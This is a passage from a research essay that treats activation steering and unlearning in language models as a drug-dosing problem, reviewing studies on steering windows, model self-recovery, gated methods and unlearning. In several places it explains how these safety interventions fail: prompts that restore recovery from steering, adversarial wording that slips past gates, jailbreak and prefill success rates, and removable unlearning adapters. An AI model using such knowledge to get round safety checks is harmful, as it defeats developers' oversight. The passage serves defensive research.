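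A larger model may also need stronger steering because it assigns the fact a higher probability to begin with. Suppose a small model gives "falcon" a probability of 80% and "owl" 20%, while a large one gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. If each unit of steering shifts the log-odds equally in both models, the large one needs about five times as much steering to make the two answers equally likely (ln 999 is about 6.9, and ln 4 is about 1.4). The window could therefore close even if the large model were no more resistant to each unit of steering.

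### Redundancy or recovery

The author offers two explanations for the trend, with different implications for safety. The first is that a larger model may retrieve a well-known fact in several layers, so that later layers supply "falcon" again after the vector has disturbed an earlier one. This redundancy would make false facts hard to instil but would not necessarily protect other behaviours. The second is active recovery, in which the model starts to follow the vector, then detects the error and corrects it. This could weaken many kinds of steering.

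The experiment's scoring method gives us reason to favour redundancy as the explanation. A reply such as "It's an owl. Wait, no, it's a falcon" would have counted as a success for steering because it contains the word "owl", so spoken self-correction can't explain why the largest models never gave the wrong answer. In the discussion below the post, the author also came to suspect that redundant recall was the main cause.

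### How often models correct themselves

The post's evidence for active recovery comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered this model and four smaller ones toward topics unrelated to the prompt. In one case, they asked Llama how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It started writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability while the steering was still active.

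They used 38 prompts that asked for explanations and collected at least 4,500 replies per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each reply into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. For each steering direction, they looked for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, which made the disruption roughly equal across models.

Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its replies, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, started again in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.

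Even Llama 3.3 70B made a successful explicit recovery in fewer than 4% of steered replies. The true recovery rate may be higher, because a model can return to the topic without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count those cases too, but their automatic judge gave much higher scores than a human did.

The results also don't show that size causes recovery. Gemma 2 27B rarely recovered, and Llama 3.3 70B differs from the other models in training as well as size. The researchers steered Llama at 41% of its depth, compared with 48–62% for the others, partly because recovery was easier to see there. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which the model can recover.

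Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the off-topic openings that the steered model had written. The unsteered copy started again 7–13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. The steered model started again only 2–3% of the time on the same prompts, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. A model can therefore start again without detecting the vector, and steering makes recovery less likely.

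After a restart, Llama stayed on topic better than its recent text alone seemed to explain. Its continuations scored 54.5 out of 100, compared with 30.4 when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 with no opening. Selection may explain part of this difference because the researchers started from episodes in which the model had successfully corrected itself.

A safety vector might provoke less of this recovery because steering toward body positions produces obvious mistakes, while steering toward honesty or refusal may produce text that looks normal. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues filtered out abstract directions, such as declining a request diplomatically. They didn't test recovery from safety-related steering.

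Prompting can make recovery much more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. If the same instruction works against safety steering, a user could raise the lower edge of the window by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### Honesty and compassion in larger models

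Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered the same Llama model much more successfully in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B either to conceal a failure from the user it affected or to be dismissive toward people in distress, then steered the models back toward honesty or compassion.

Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on the target trait and again on coherence. Herbster and colleagues chose the settings that had the strongest effect while keeping at least 90% of a properly instructed model's coherence. The table compares ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token, with a selective method that changes only tokens whose activations look misaligned.

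| Model and trait | Malicious instructions, no steering | Ordinary steering | Selective steering | Good instructions, no steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 24 | 75 | 62 | 93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | 25 | 78 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | 31 | 80 | 54 | 94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, compassion | 20 | 71 | 78 | 83 |

Coherence stayed between 87 and 95 in all eight steered conditions. The effect lasted through five-turn conversations for honesty and ten-turn conversations for compassion, so Llama's ability to correct itself didn't undo it. On MASK, a separate test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty vector raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 77.1% with ordinary steering and 75.5% with selective steering. Herbster and colleagues kept the same settings for MASK, so the gain doesn't come from tuning the strength to its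 questions.

The coherence ratings did not reflect all of the damage. In Llama, ordinary steering lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion, while selective steering lowered it by 3.3 and 0.1 points. If the largest acceptable loss is five points, only selective steering stays within the limit, and it does so for both traits. Its honesty score of 62 is still far below the 93 that the model reaches with good instructions.

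A 70-billion-parameter model can therefore have a window, at least for a moderate improvement in these traits. The experiment doesn't show whether the window is wider or narrower than in a smaller model, because it included no smaller versions of Llama or Qwen.

The steering target may explain much of the contrast with Gemma 3. Llama's training already favours honesty, and Herbster and colleagues were restoring a behaviour that malicious instructions had suppressed. The caracara vector had to override something the model knew. Bas and Novak saw a similar contrast between traits and facts within one 8-billion-parameter model. Steering against evaluation awareness probably falls in between. As the post's author notes, the model infers from hints whether a conversation is a test, and it may hold that belief less firmly than a well-known fact.

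### Conflicting results on size

Direct comparisons across sizes disagree. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward and away from refusal, and found that the largest effect shrank with size. They suggest that the extra computation in a larger model drowns out the vector. Their fitted formula is

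$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where *x* is the number of parameters in billions and *y* is the peak effect. It gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline is therefore between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The formula also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so a close fit says little about other sizes.

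Ali and colleagues added each vector at a fixed strength and didn't measure capability, so a weaker effect in a larger model doesn't show that the window is narrower. The larger model may only need a higher dose, as with a less potent drug.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports the opposite, that newer and larger models are more steerable. The study covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that in Pythia, a family of research models, the average effect of steering rose about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, but levelled off after 2.8 billion. These results concern efficacy, so they too leave the upper edge of the window unknown.

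When researchers have measured damage in models of two sizes, the larger model has sometimes done better. Yang and colleagues found that effect and damage rose together in both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. But with the every-layer method A-PSR, the larger version lost about half as much relevance and fluency per point of effect.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families in *Steering off Course* and found substantial variation between models. A trend across only three or four models could therefore easily come from something other than size.

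### A fair test of scaling

A better experiment would compare several model sizes from one family, all trained in the same way, and repeat the comparison in other families. It would include different kinds of target, such as a trait that training encourages, a trait that training discourages and a false fact. To control for confidence, researchers could choose facts separately for each model, using only those it answers correctly with a probability of about 95%. If the window still shrank with size, greater confidence couldn't be the reason.

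The experiment should report relative doses, because raw coefficients can differ widely between models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that one method needed coefficients over 20 times smaller in Llama 3.2 3B than in two other small models. A window's width is best expressed as its upper edge divided by its lower edge.

Each model also needs its own search for the best layer. Herbster and colleagues found the best layers about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen. The steered tokens should stay the same across models, because the choice of tokens can matter as much as strength. In Llama, ordinary steering raised honesty to 75 when applied to both the prompt and the reply, but only to 38 when applied to the reply alone.

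Vector quality is harder to equalise, because even vectors built from the same examples may be specific to their target in one model and not in another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for a chosen task with others of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, while three of the comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67. Researchers would need matched controls at every model size, or they might mistake a poor vector for a model that is hard to steer.

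The capability tests should be the same for every model and long enough to detect the losses that matter. A budget fixed in points could make the window seem to change with model size when only the starting score has changed, because larger models start with higher scores. On a four-option test, a five-point loss is a quarter of the lead over guessing for a model that scores 45%, but only a twelfth for one that scores 85%.

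Two variations would help to separate redundancy from recovery. The first is to make the models answer in one word, so that they can't correct themselves partway through an answer. If the window reopened, that would suggest active recovery. The second is to steer at several layers. If that reopened the window, redundant recall would be more likely. In that case better methods could keep steering usable, but, as the post's author points out, developers would have to keep finding them as models improved.

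## What widens the window?

A therapeutic window widens when the damage curve moves to higher doses or the efficacy curve moves to lower ones. Most recent methods target the damage curve by steering only the text that needs it, changing the geometry of the steering, or blocking weight updates that would harm other knowledge. A few change how developers train the model, so that it tolerates the intervention better or doesn't need it.

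### Steering only some inputs

A gate is a test that switches an intervention on for some inputs and off for others. The fragile imaginary model from the theory of the curves (*k* = 0.5) lost about 23 points of accuracy at the dose that produced 95% aligned answers. If a gate switches the vector on for only 1% of ordinary questions, the average loss falls to about 0.2 points, which makes that dose tolerable.

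The gate also limits efficacy, because it will miss some prompts that need steering. Without steering, 25% of this model's answers were aligned. If the gate misses 30% of the relevant prompts, the aligned share at the same dose is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 25%, or 74%. Raising the dose can't lift that share above 77.5%, so the gated model can't meet a target of 95%.

Miss rates of this size do occur. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tried two gates for steering Llama 2 7B toward refusal. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, flagged none of the ordinary questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, but only 70% of the adversarial prompts. A simple classifier that read the model's own activations flagged 67% of the adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 20% of the ordinary questions. Some of the adversarial prompts, such as requests for crime fiction,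 weren't clearly harmful, so the true miss rates were probably lower.

An average can also hide the damage from false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the imaginary model loses 4.6 points on average, which is within a five-point limit. But people whose questions wrongly trigger the gate get answers from a model that has lost the full 23 points.

### StTP and StMP

Gates can also work on single tokens. Herbster and colleagues developed two such methods, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP). StMP is the selective method that preserved Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU scores well.

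Both begin with a linear classifier that separates the activations of honest answers from those of dishonest ones. The classifier supplies a direction and a boundary *m*. As the model runs, the method calculates each token's position ρ along that direction. If ρ is at or above *m*, the token stays as it is. If ρ is below *m*, the method moves it to a new position ρ′:

$$\text{StTP: } \rho' = \mu + \alpha\sigma \qquad\qquad \text{StMP: } \rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho)$$

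Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' positions. StTP moves every token below the boundary to the same target. StMP with α = 1 reflects each of these tokens across the boundary, and a larger α moves it further.

Suppose the boundary is at 0, StTP's target is 5, and StMP uses an α of 4:

| Token's position | After StTP | After StMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (clearly dishonest) | 5 | 14 |
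| −0.1 (borderline) | 5 | 0.7 |
| 1 (honest) | 1 | 1 |

StTP pushes a borderline token almost as far as a dishonest one, while StMP barely moves the borderline token. This difference matters when the boundary is in the wrong place for ordinary text. In Llama, many neutral tokens fell below or close to the honesty boundary, so StTP steered the model on questions unrelated to honesty.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty score | MMLU change | Compassion score | MMLU change |
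| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform steering | 75 | −13 points | 78 | −7 points |
| StTP | 77 | −16 points | 75 | −4 points |
| StMP | 62 | −3 points | 71 | −0.1 points |

These results use one chosen setting per method, but Herbster and colleagues also ran the capability tests at other strengths. StMP stayed close to the unsteered model on all three benchmarks throughout its tested range, whereas uniform steering toward compassion pushed MMLU below 25% as strength increased. However, the methods weren't compared at equal efficacy. StMP produced less honesty than uniform steering, and a weaker uniform dose would also have done less damage. The chosen honesty settings for StTP and StMP were the highest tested, so the upper edges of their windows are unknown.

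StTP's capability loss complicates another result. In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors toward honesty. The other side's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They attribute the change to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But StTP with the same honesty vector lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors steered with StTP may have played worse, and the StMP result is better evidence that honesty caused the change.

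### Scaling the dose for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the on-off gate with a sliding one. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering method that turns an activation *h* into a steered activation *T*(*h*):

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

The gate value *g* lies between 0 and 1. If the underlying method adds a vector α*v*, the result is *h* + *g*α*v*, so each token receives a share *g* of the full dose.

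To reduce toxic language, they trained one small classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, and used each classifier's estimated probability of toxicity as the gate *g*. The classifiers learned from activations averaged over whole sentences, because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. When the model runs, the gate applies to each token separately.

The table gives toxicity scores at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3% of its original value. CAST is an earlier method with an on-off gate.

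| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA, uniform | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

The advantage over uniform steering doesn't depend on this one budget. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength from 0 to 10, and at any given toxicity level the gated versions had higher MMLU scores and lower perplexity. At a strength of 1, DSAS left slightly more toxicity than uniform steering because it steered most tokens at less than full strength. Its benefit came from making higher strengths usable. DSAS's advantage over other gates is less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, CAST beat DSAS when DSAS controlled either of two other steering methods instead of CAA.

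A demonstration with harmless content shows how the gate preserves a model's output on unrelated prompts. The researchers steered a model away from bananas, using refusals as the target behaviour. When given the opening of a story about an old man in a forest, the model wrote about computer code under uniform CAA steering but continued the story under DSAS at twice the strength.

DSAS depends on how well its classifiers separate the two kinds of text. If they can't separate them, *g* stays near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength, which is uniform steering again. An attacker may also be able to lower *g* with adversarial wording, if such wording disguises a harmful request's activations, as Goyal and Daumé suggested.

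### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. Some newer methods rotate the activation instead, which keeps its length fixed, on the theory that direction encodes the meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this theory on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

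They first trained classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did almost as well as those given the full activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. The concepts are therefore encoded mostly in the activation's direction.

Length still affects how much damage steering does. Aparin and Gaintseva controlled the two separately:

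$$h' = \beta\,r\left(t\,s + \sqrt{1-t^2}\;w\right)$$

Here *r* is the activation's original length, *s* is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and *w* is the unit vector in the direction of the rest of the activation. The target *t* is the cosine between the steered activation and the concept's direction. The factor β rescales the length, and β = 1 preserves the length exactly.

Rotating an activation toward a concept at fixed length can hurt at high strength. If the activation starts perpendicular to the concept, the rotation shrinks everything else in the activation, whereas ordinary addition leaves everything else unchanged and makes the activation longer.

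| Target cosine *t* | Size of everything else, fixed length | Total length, ordinary addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99% | 101% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 105% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 115% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 140% |

At a target of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the target concept stayed within about 2.5 points. The longer activation therefore reduced damage and left efficacy almost unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva tested four angles and four lengths, so the gain doesn't come from one tuned setting. But 1.2 was the largest β they tried, and at the highest angle it always gave the lowest perplexity, so the best value may be higher.

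They suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. But lengthening an activation doesn't change its proportions, and these models rescale activations before each later layer uses them. The benefit may instead come from making the later layers' contributions relatively smaller. Any explanation must also account for why restoring the original length after ordinary CAA had little effect on the model's behavior. Length mattered most when they forced every token to the same angle.

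This approach adds a second number to tune, with no rule for choosing it. All of the experiments steered one layer, three quarters of the way through the model, and the best length could differ at other layers.

### Disruption masking

Unlearning also damages related knowledge. In an example from *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The model had apparently lost part of its understanding of the word "capital".

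Most unlearning methods cause capability damage and try to repair it by training on a retain set. Disruption masking blocks the damaging updates beforehand. At each step, it calculates two gradients for every weight, one for the unlearning loss and one for the loss on retained text, and updates the weight only if both have the same sign. Training lowers a loss by moving each weight against its gradient, so when the signs match, the step that helps unlearning should also help retention.

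Suppose a model has two weights, with unlearning gradients of 3 and 1 and retain gradients of 1 and −3. An ordinary unlearning step improves retention through the first weight and harms it equally through the second, so the total effect on retention is zero (3 × 1 + 1 × −3). An older method that only makes the two gradients perpendicular would therefore allow the whole step, while disruption masking allows only the change to the first weight. Disruption masking worked better in the progress report, probably because the retain set is only a sample, and a harm and a benefit that cancel on it may not cancel on other text.

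The full method, MUDMAN, combines masking with meta-learning, in which a copy of the model repeatedly relearns the unwanted knowledge so that training can find and remove it. MUDMAN reportedly outperformed TAR, the previous best method, by 40%. This single figure is for the combination, so it doesn't show how the effects of masking alone change with strength.

A commenter on the report objected that in one comparison the loss on retained text had risen enough to make the model much less useful. A researcher on the project replied that slower unlearning would have done less damage but taken much longer. So part of the advantage may be speed, with a smaller improvement in the best achievable trade-off. The researcher also agreed that the fall in WMDP accuracy was disappointing. A later version, which removes irrelevant parts of the activations before calculating the gradients, lowered WMDP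 accuracy from 40% to 28% with a very small rise in loss on ordinary web text.

Masking protects only the knowledge that the retain examples use. It also can't remove the dangerous use of a fact while keeping the useful one. If forgetting the fact and retaining it require opposite changes to every relevant weight, the mask blocks the whole update.

### Editing in the null space

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* limits the directions of an edit instead of checking each weight. Its method, UUE, inserts small removable modules called adapters into the middle layers without changing the original weights. It collects the activations of retained text at those layers and finds the directions that this text hardly uses, called the approximate null space. The adapters can then change an activation only in proportion to its component along those directions. Activations from retained text have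 almost no such component, so they pass through nearly unchanged.

Within this limit, UUE pushes the activations of hazardous text away from the state that would make the original answer most likely. The dual-use problem remains, because no permitted edit can affect hazardous text that also has no component along the allowed directions.

On Zephyr 7B, UUE lowered WMDP accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% in biology and from 44.5% to 33.8% in cybersecurity, which is 70% and 55% of the possible fall to chance (25%). MMLU accuracy on topics close to biology and cybersecurity fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. RMU lowered it further, to 42.4%, and left a higher WMDP score in biology but a lower one in cybersecurity. UUE improved the trade-off, but a 12-point loss in neighbouring subjects would still exceed most limits on capability loss, and much of the hazardous knowledge remained.

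The WMDP figures come from one tuned setting per model. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, UUE's developers also varied the strength of the penalty on large edits and found a continuous trade-off between forgetting and retention. The method can edit only along directions that retained text uses less than a set cutoff. When they loosened this cutoff tenfold from the chosen value, the model forgot almost nothing more, and its general performance fell from 0.520 to 0.504.

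The protection again depends on the retain set. When the developers sharply cut the number of general texts in it, the model lost more of its other knowledge, while the intended forgetting stayed about the same. If a developer publishes the model, anyone can restore the original by deleting the adapters.

### Gated redirection

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, which uses a gate to suppress hazardous knowledge without any training. GUARD-IT sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and stores the average activation for each cluster. When a user asks a question, a small separate model compares its topic with the clusters. If none is close enough, the main model runs normally. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the matching clusters, removes the part shared with retained text,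 and rotates the main model's activations away from the result, keeping their length fixed.

On Zephyr 7B, the WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is 92% of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. With RMU, the WMDP cybersecurity score was 28.20% and MMLU was 57.50%. This compares the methods at one setting each. The MMLU average also can't show whether the gate activates on harmless questions about computer security, the subject most at risk.

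The gate was essential in tests on TOFU. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every input of a 1-billion-parameter model, its general performance fell to zero. With the gate, performance stayed within 0.01 of the original model's. To check what the rotation added, they kept the gate and replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The forgetting score dropped from 0.68 to 0.13, because the instruction left the correct answer almost as probable as before.

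The gate fired on 86% of the questions about forgotten authors and only 1% of unrelated inputs. When the researchers wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts, it fired on 74% of them. When the gate misses a question, the model answers it with its knowledge intact.

Suppression can also reveal what a developer wanted to hide. The rotation makes forgotten text unusually improbable, so an attacker who knows this and is given one forgotten and one unseen example could pick out the forgotten one about 75% of the time. The knowledge stays in the weights, so GUARD-IT suits models that a company runs on its own servers but offers no protection once the weights are public.

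### Training a model to tolerate steering

A developer can also make the model less sensitive to side effects. Stickland and colleagues did this in 2024 with KL-then-steer. They added random steering vectors to Llama 2 7B while training it on ordinary questions, and penalised the KL divergence between its steered output and the original model's unsteered output. The model learned to answer ordinary questions normally despite the vectors. Steering still affected its responses to jailbreak prompts because they looked different from the training questions.

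The table compares the original and trained models at three strengths. Prefill attacks supply the first words of a harmful answer. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Strength | Jailbreak success, original | Jailbreak success, trained | Prefill success, original | Prefill success, trained | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.4% | 92% | 90% | 6.53 | 6.63 |
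| 0.50 | 19.3% | 17.7% | 86% | 88% | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 74% | 74% | 4.67 | 5.17 |

Training reduced the damage at both non-zero strengths. At 0.5, the model lost 0.20 points on MT-Bench instead of 0.48. The window therefore extended to higher strengths, but steering remained weak, and prefill attacks succeeded 74% of the time even at 0.75. Stickland and colleagues report a 44% reduction in jailbreak success for their best combination, which included ordinary safety fine-tuning. However, their main table shows a reduction of about a third for that combination, and fine-tuning without steering achieved almost as much.

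The tolerance did carry over to another behaviour. When both models were steered against sycophancy at the same strength, the trained model chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often than the original model.

This kind of training teaches the model to ignore steering on prompts that resemble ordinary questions, so the model may also ignore steering on harmful requests in plain wording.

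### Preventive steering and filtered data

Preventive steering intervenes during training and stops before anyone uses the model. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which studied traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination that fine-tuning on flawed data can strengthen. To prevent this, the researchers used a vector to steer the model toward the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The vector already supplied the trait, so fine-tuning built less of it into the weights. When they removed the vector afterwards, the trait was weaker than after ordinary fine-tuning.

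In tests at several strengths on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, preventive steering preserved MMLU scores better than steering against the trait after fine-tuning. But a developer has to know in advance which trait the data will strengthen, and a vector for sycophancy may do nothing about a fault that nobody anticipated.

Developers can intervene even earlier against hazardous knowledge by filtering it out of the pretraining data, so that the model doesn't learn it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, a much harsher relearning test than the ones that restored knowledge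 after RMU.

The dose here is how much text the filter removes. The researchers compared too few filters to trace a full curve, and each new point requires training another model. A strict filter may also discard useful virology, and a developer who discovers this afterwards can't simply turn the strength down. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool.

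## Where does the comparison with drugs mislead?

The Hill equation assumes that every subject has a threshold dose above which the drug works. Some prompts have no such threshold, because steering moves the model's answer in the wrong direction and stronger steering moves it further.

### Prompts that respond in reverse

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found many prompts on which steering toward a behaviour made the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B less likely to show it. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, each set about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour, and fitted a straight line to the results. In several sets,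 the line sloped downward for almost half of the questions.

Averages can hide this completely. Suppose an unsteered model has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly. Each unit of steering raises the log-odds of the right answer by 3 on 70% of prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other 30%. The average log-odds rise by 1.8 per unit, without limit, so the intervention looks successful. But the share of right answers climbs from 50% to a peak of about 75%, then falls back toward 70%, so no dose reaches 95%. A researcher who saw only the share of right answers might mistake the decline for general damage from too high a dose.

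Drugs have the opposite of their intended effect in some patients, such as those who become agitated after taking a sedative. But regulators would be unlikely to approve a sedative that agitated nearly half the people who took it.

Part of the reversal came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in their training examples, so that "A" and "B" each marked the desired answer half the time. The models were still easier to steer toward "A" in some question sets and toward "B" in others. This bias explained much of the variation between questions in some sets, but in many sets it left most of the variation unexplained.

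Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a deeper cause, using 36 of these question sets and the same Llama model. At a strength of 1, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions (3% to 50% across sets). This counts any shift, however small, so the share of answers that changed may be much smaller.

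Steering was less reliable for behaviours whose training pairs pointed in many different directions. The steering vector is the average of those directions, so when they vary widely it fits few of them. Steering was also less reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped more along the vector. A developer can calculate both the spread and the overlap before steering the model.

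Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet each one pushed the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Braun concludes that the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single direction, so no single vector can control them. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions and one model released in 2023.

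Adjusting an intervention's strength for each prompt may help, as adjusting a drug's dose for each patient does. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) try several strengths on each prompt and compare the results. They report an improvement on over 77% of prompts.

### Attackers look for the worst case

Patients don't usually try to make their medicine fail, but a hostile chatbot user can keep rewording a request until one version gets past the intervention. The prompts that matter most are therefore the ones on which the intervention is weakest. Tan and colleagues argue that steering has to work on all inputs to be useful.

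The table shows an attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer if each attempt is an independent draw from the same set of harmful prompts.

| Harmful prompts declined | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If one wording fails, similar wordings will probably fail too, which makes these figures too high. But attackers also learn from each reply and share the wordings that work, which makes the figures too low.

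A drug needs a much higher dose to work in 99.9% of subjects than in 95%. For the hypothetical steep drug with an index of 4, the dose rises from 2.09 to 5.6, and the share of subjects harmed rises from 7% to 80%. Even a strict ratio such as TD1/ED99 allows an intervention to fail on 1% of prompts, and an attacker will search for those prompts.

A prompt on which the intervention has the opposite of its intended effect would be especially useful to an attacker, because strengthening the intervention would make the attack more likely to work. These experiments don't show how common such prompts are among real attacks, because Tan et al. and Braun used ordinary multiple-choice questions.

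By contrast, most people who suffer from damage aren't looking for it, so an average over ordinary users is a reasonable measure, provided that developers also check groups such as virology students who might lose much more than the average. Developers therefore need different subjects for the two curves, using the most effective attacks that skilled testers can find to measure efficacy and everyday requests to measure damage.

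The efficacy curve can also shift after release, when someone discovers a new kind of attack. The closest medical parallel is an antibiotic, which needs higher doses or stops working as bacteria evolve resistance.

### Testing every dose

Toxicologists rely on median doses partly because measuring each point on a curve uses more animals, and doctors can't give patients a harmful dose to see what happens. A model that produces gibberish at a high dose harms nobody, as long as the test keeps it from acting on the outside world.

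Ong and colleagues show how much data this makes possible. They tested about 50 steering vectors, each on up to 96 prompts at five strengths, and collected four replies to each prompt at each strength. An equivalent drug trial would give the same group of up to 96 patients about 50 drugs, testing each drug four times at each of five doses and letting the patients recover fully between tests.

This design gives a separate slope for every prompt, so it could identify prompts where steering has the reverse effect, as well as measure the average effect. It also shows that some interventions have many more side effects than others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward initiative significantly changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

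With data like these, a developer can publish both curves and the spread of responses across prompts, so there is little reason to publish only a therapeutic index. The index leaves out the slopes, and it changes when dose is measured by KL divergence instead of the coefficient. The curves will still cover only the prompts and behaviours that someone thought to test, and testing takes resources.

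### A simulated group with "no safe dose"

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment), Fukui (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the medical comparison. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B play the residents of a facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events escalated from social friction to sexual coercion and punishment.

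Some of the residents, or agents, received an extra instruction to refuse coercion and protect vulnerable people. The dose was the share of agents with this instruction. Fukui ran the simulation 15 times at each of five doses, in English and in Japanese.

The main outcome was a "collective pathology index". It converts the rates of private monologue, sexual content and protective speech to a standard scale, then adds the first two and subtracts the third. Fukui counted all three with keywords and text markers. The table shows the average index at each dose.

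| Agents with the instruction | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | 1.00 |

The instruction worked as intended in English and had the opposite effect in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". Fukui attributes this to appeals to group harmony, which don't challenge anyone's conduct. They made up about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese and 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a change in procedure.

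The evidence for the Japanese result is weak. It comes from an exploratory study, and the effect of 0.77 standard deviations has a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92. The effect didn't recur in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next 80B, whereas the English index fell in all three models. Every group also received the instruction in English, so the Japanese agents may have been reacting to the foreign language. Fukui acknowledges that the experiments can't rule this out.

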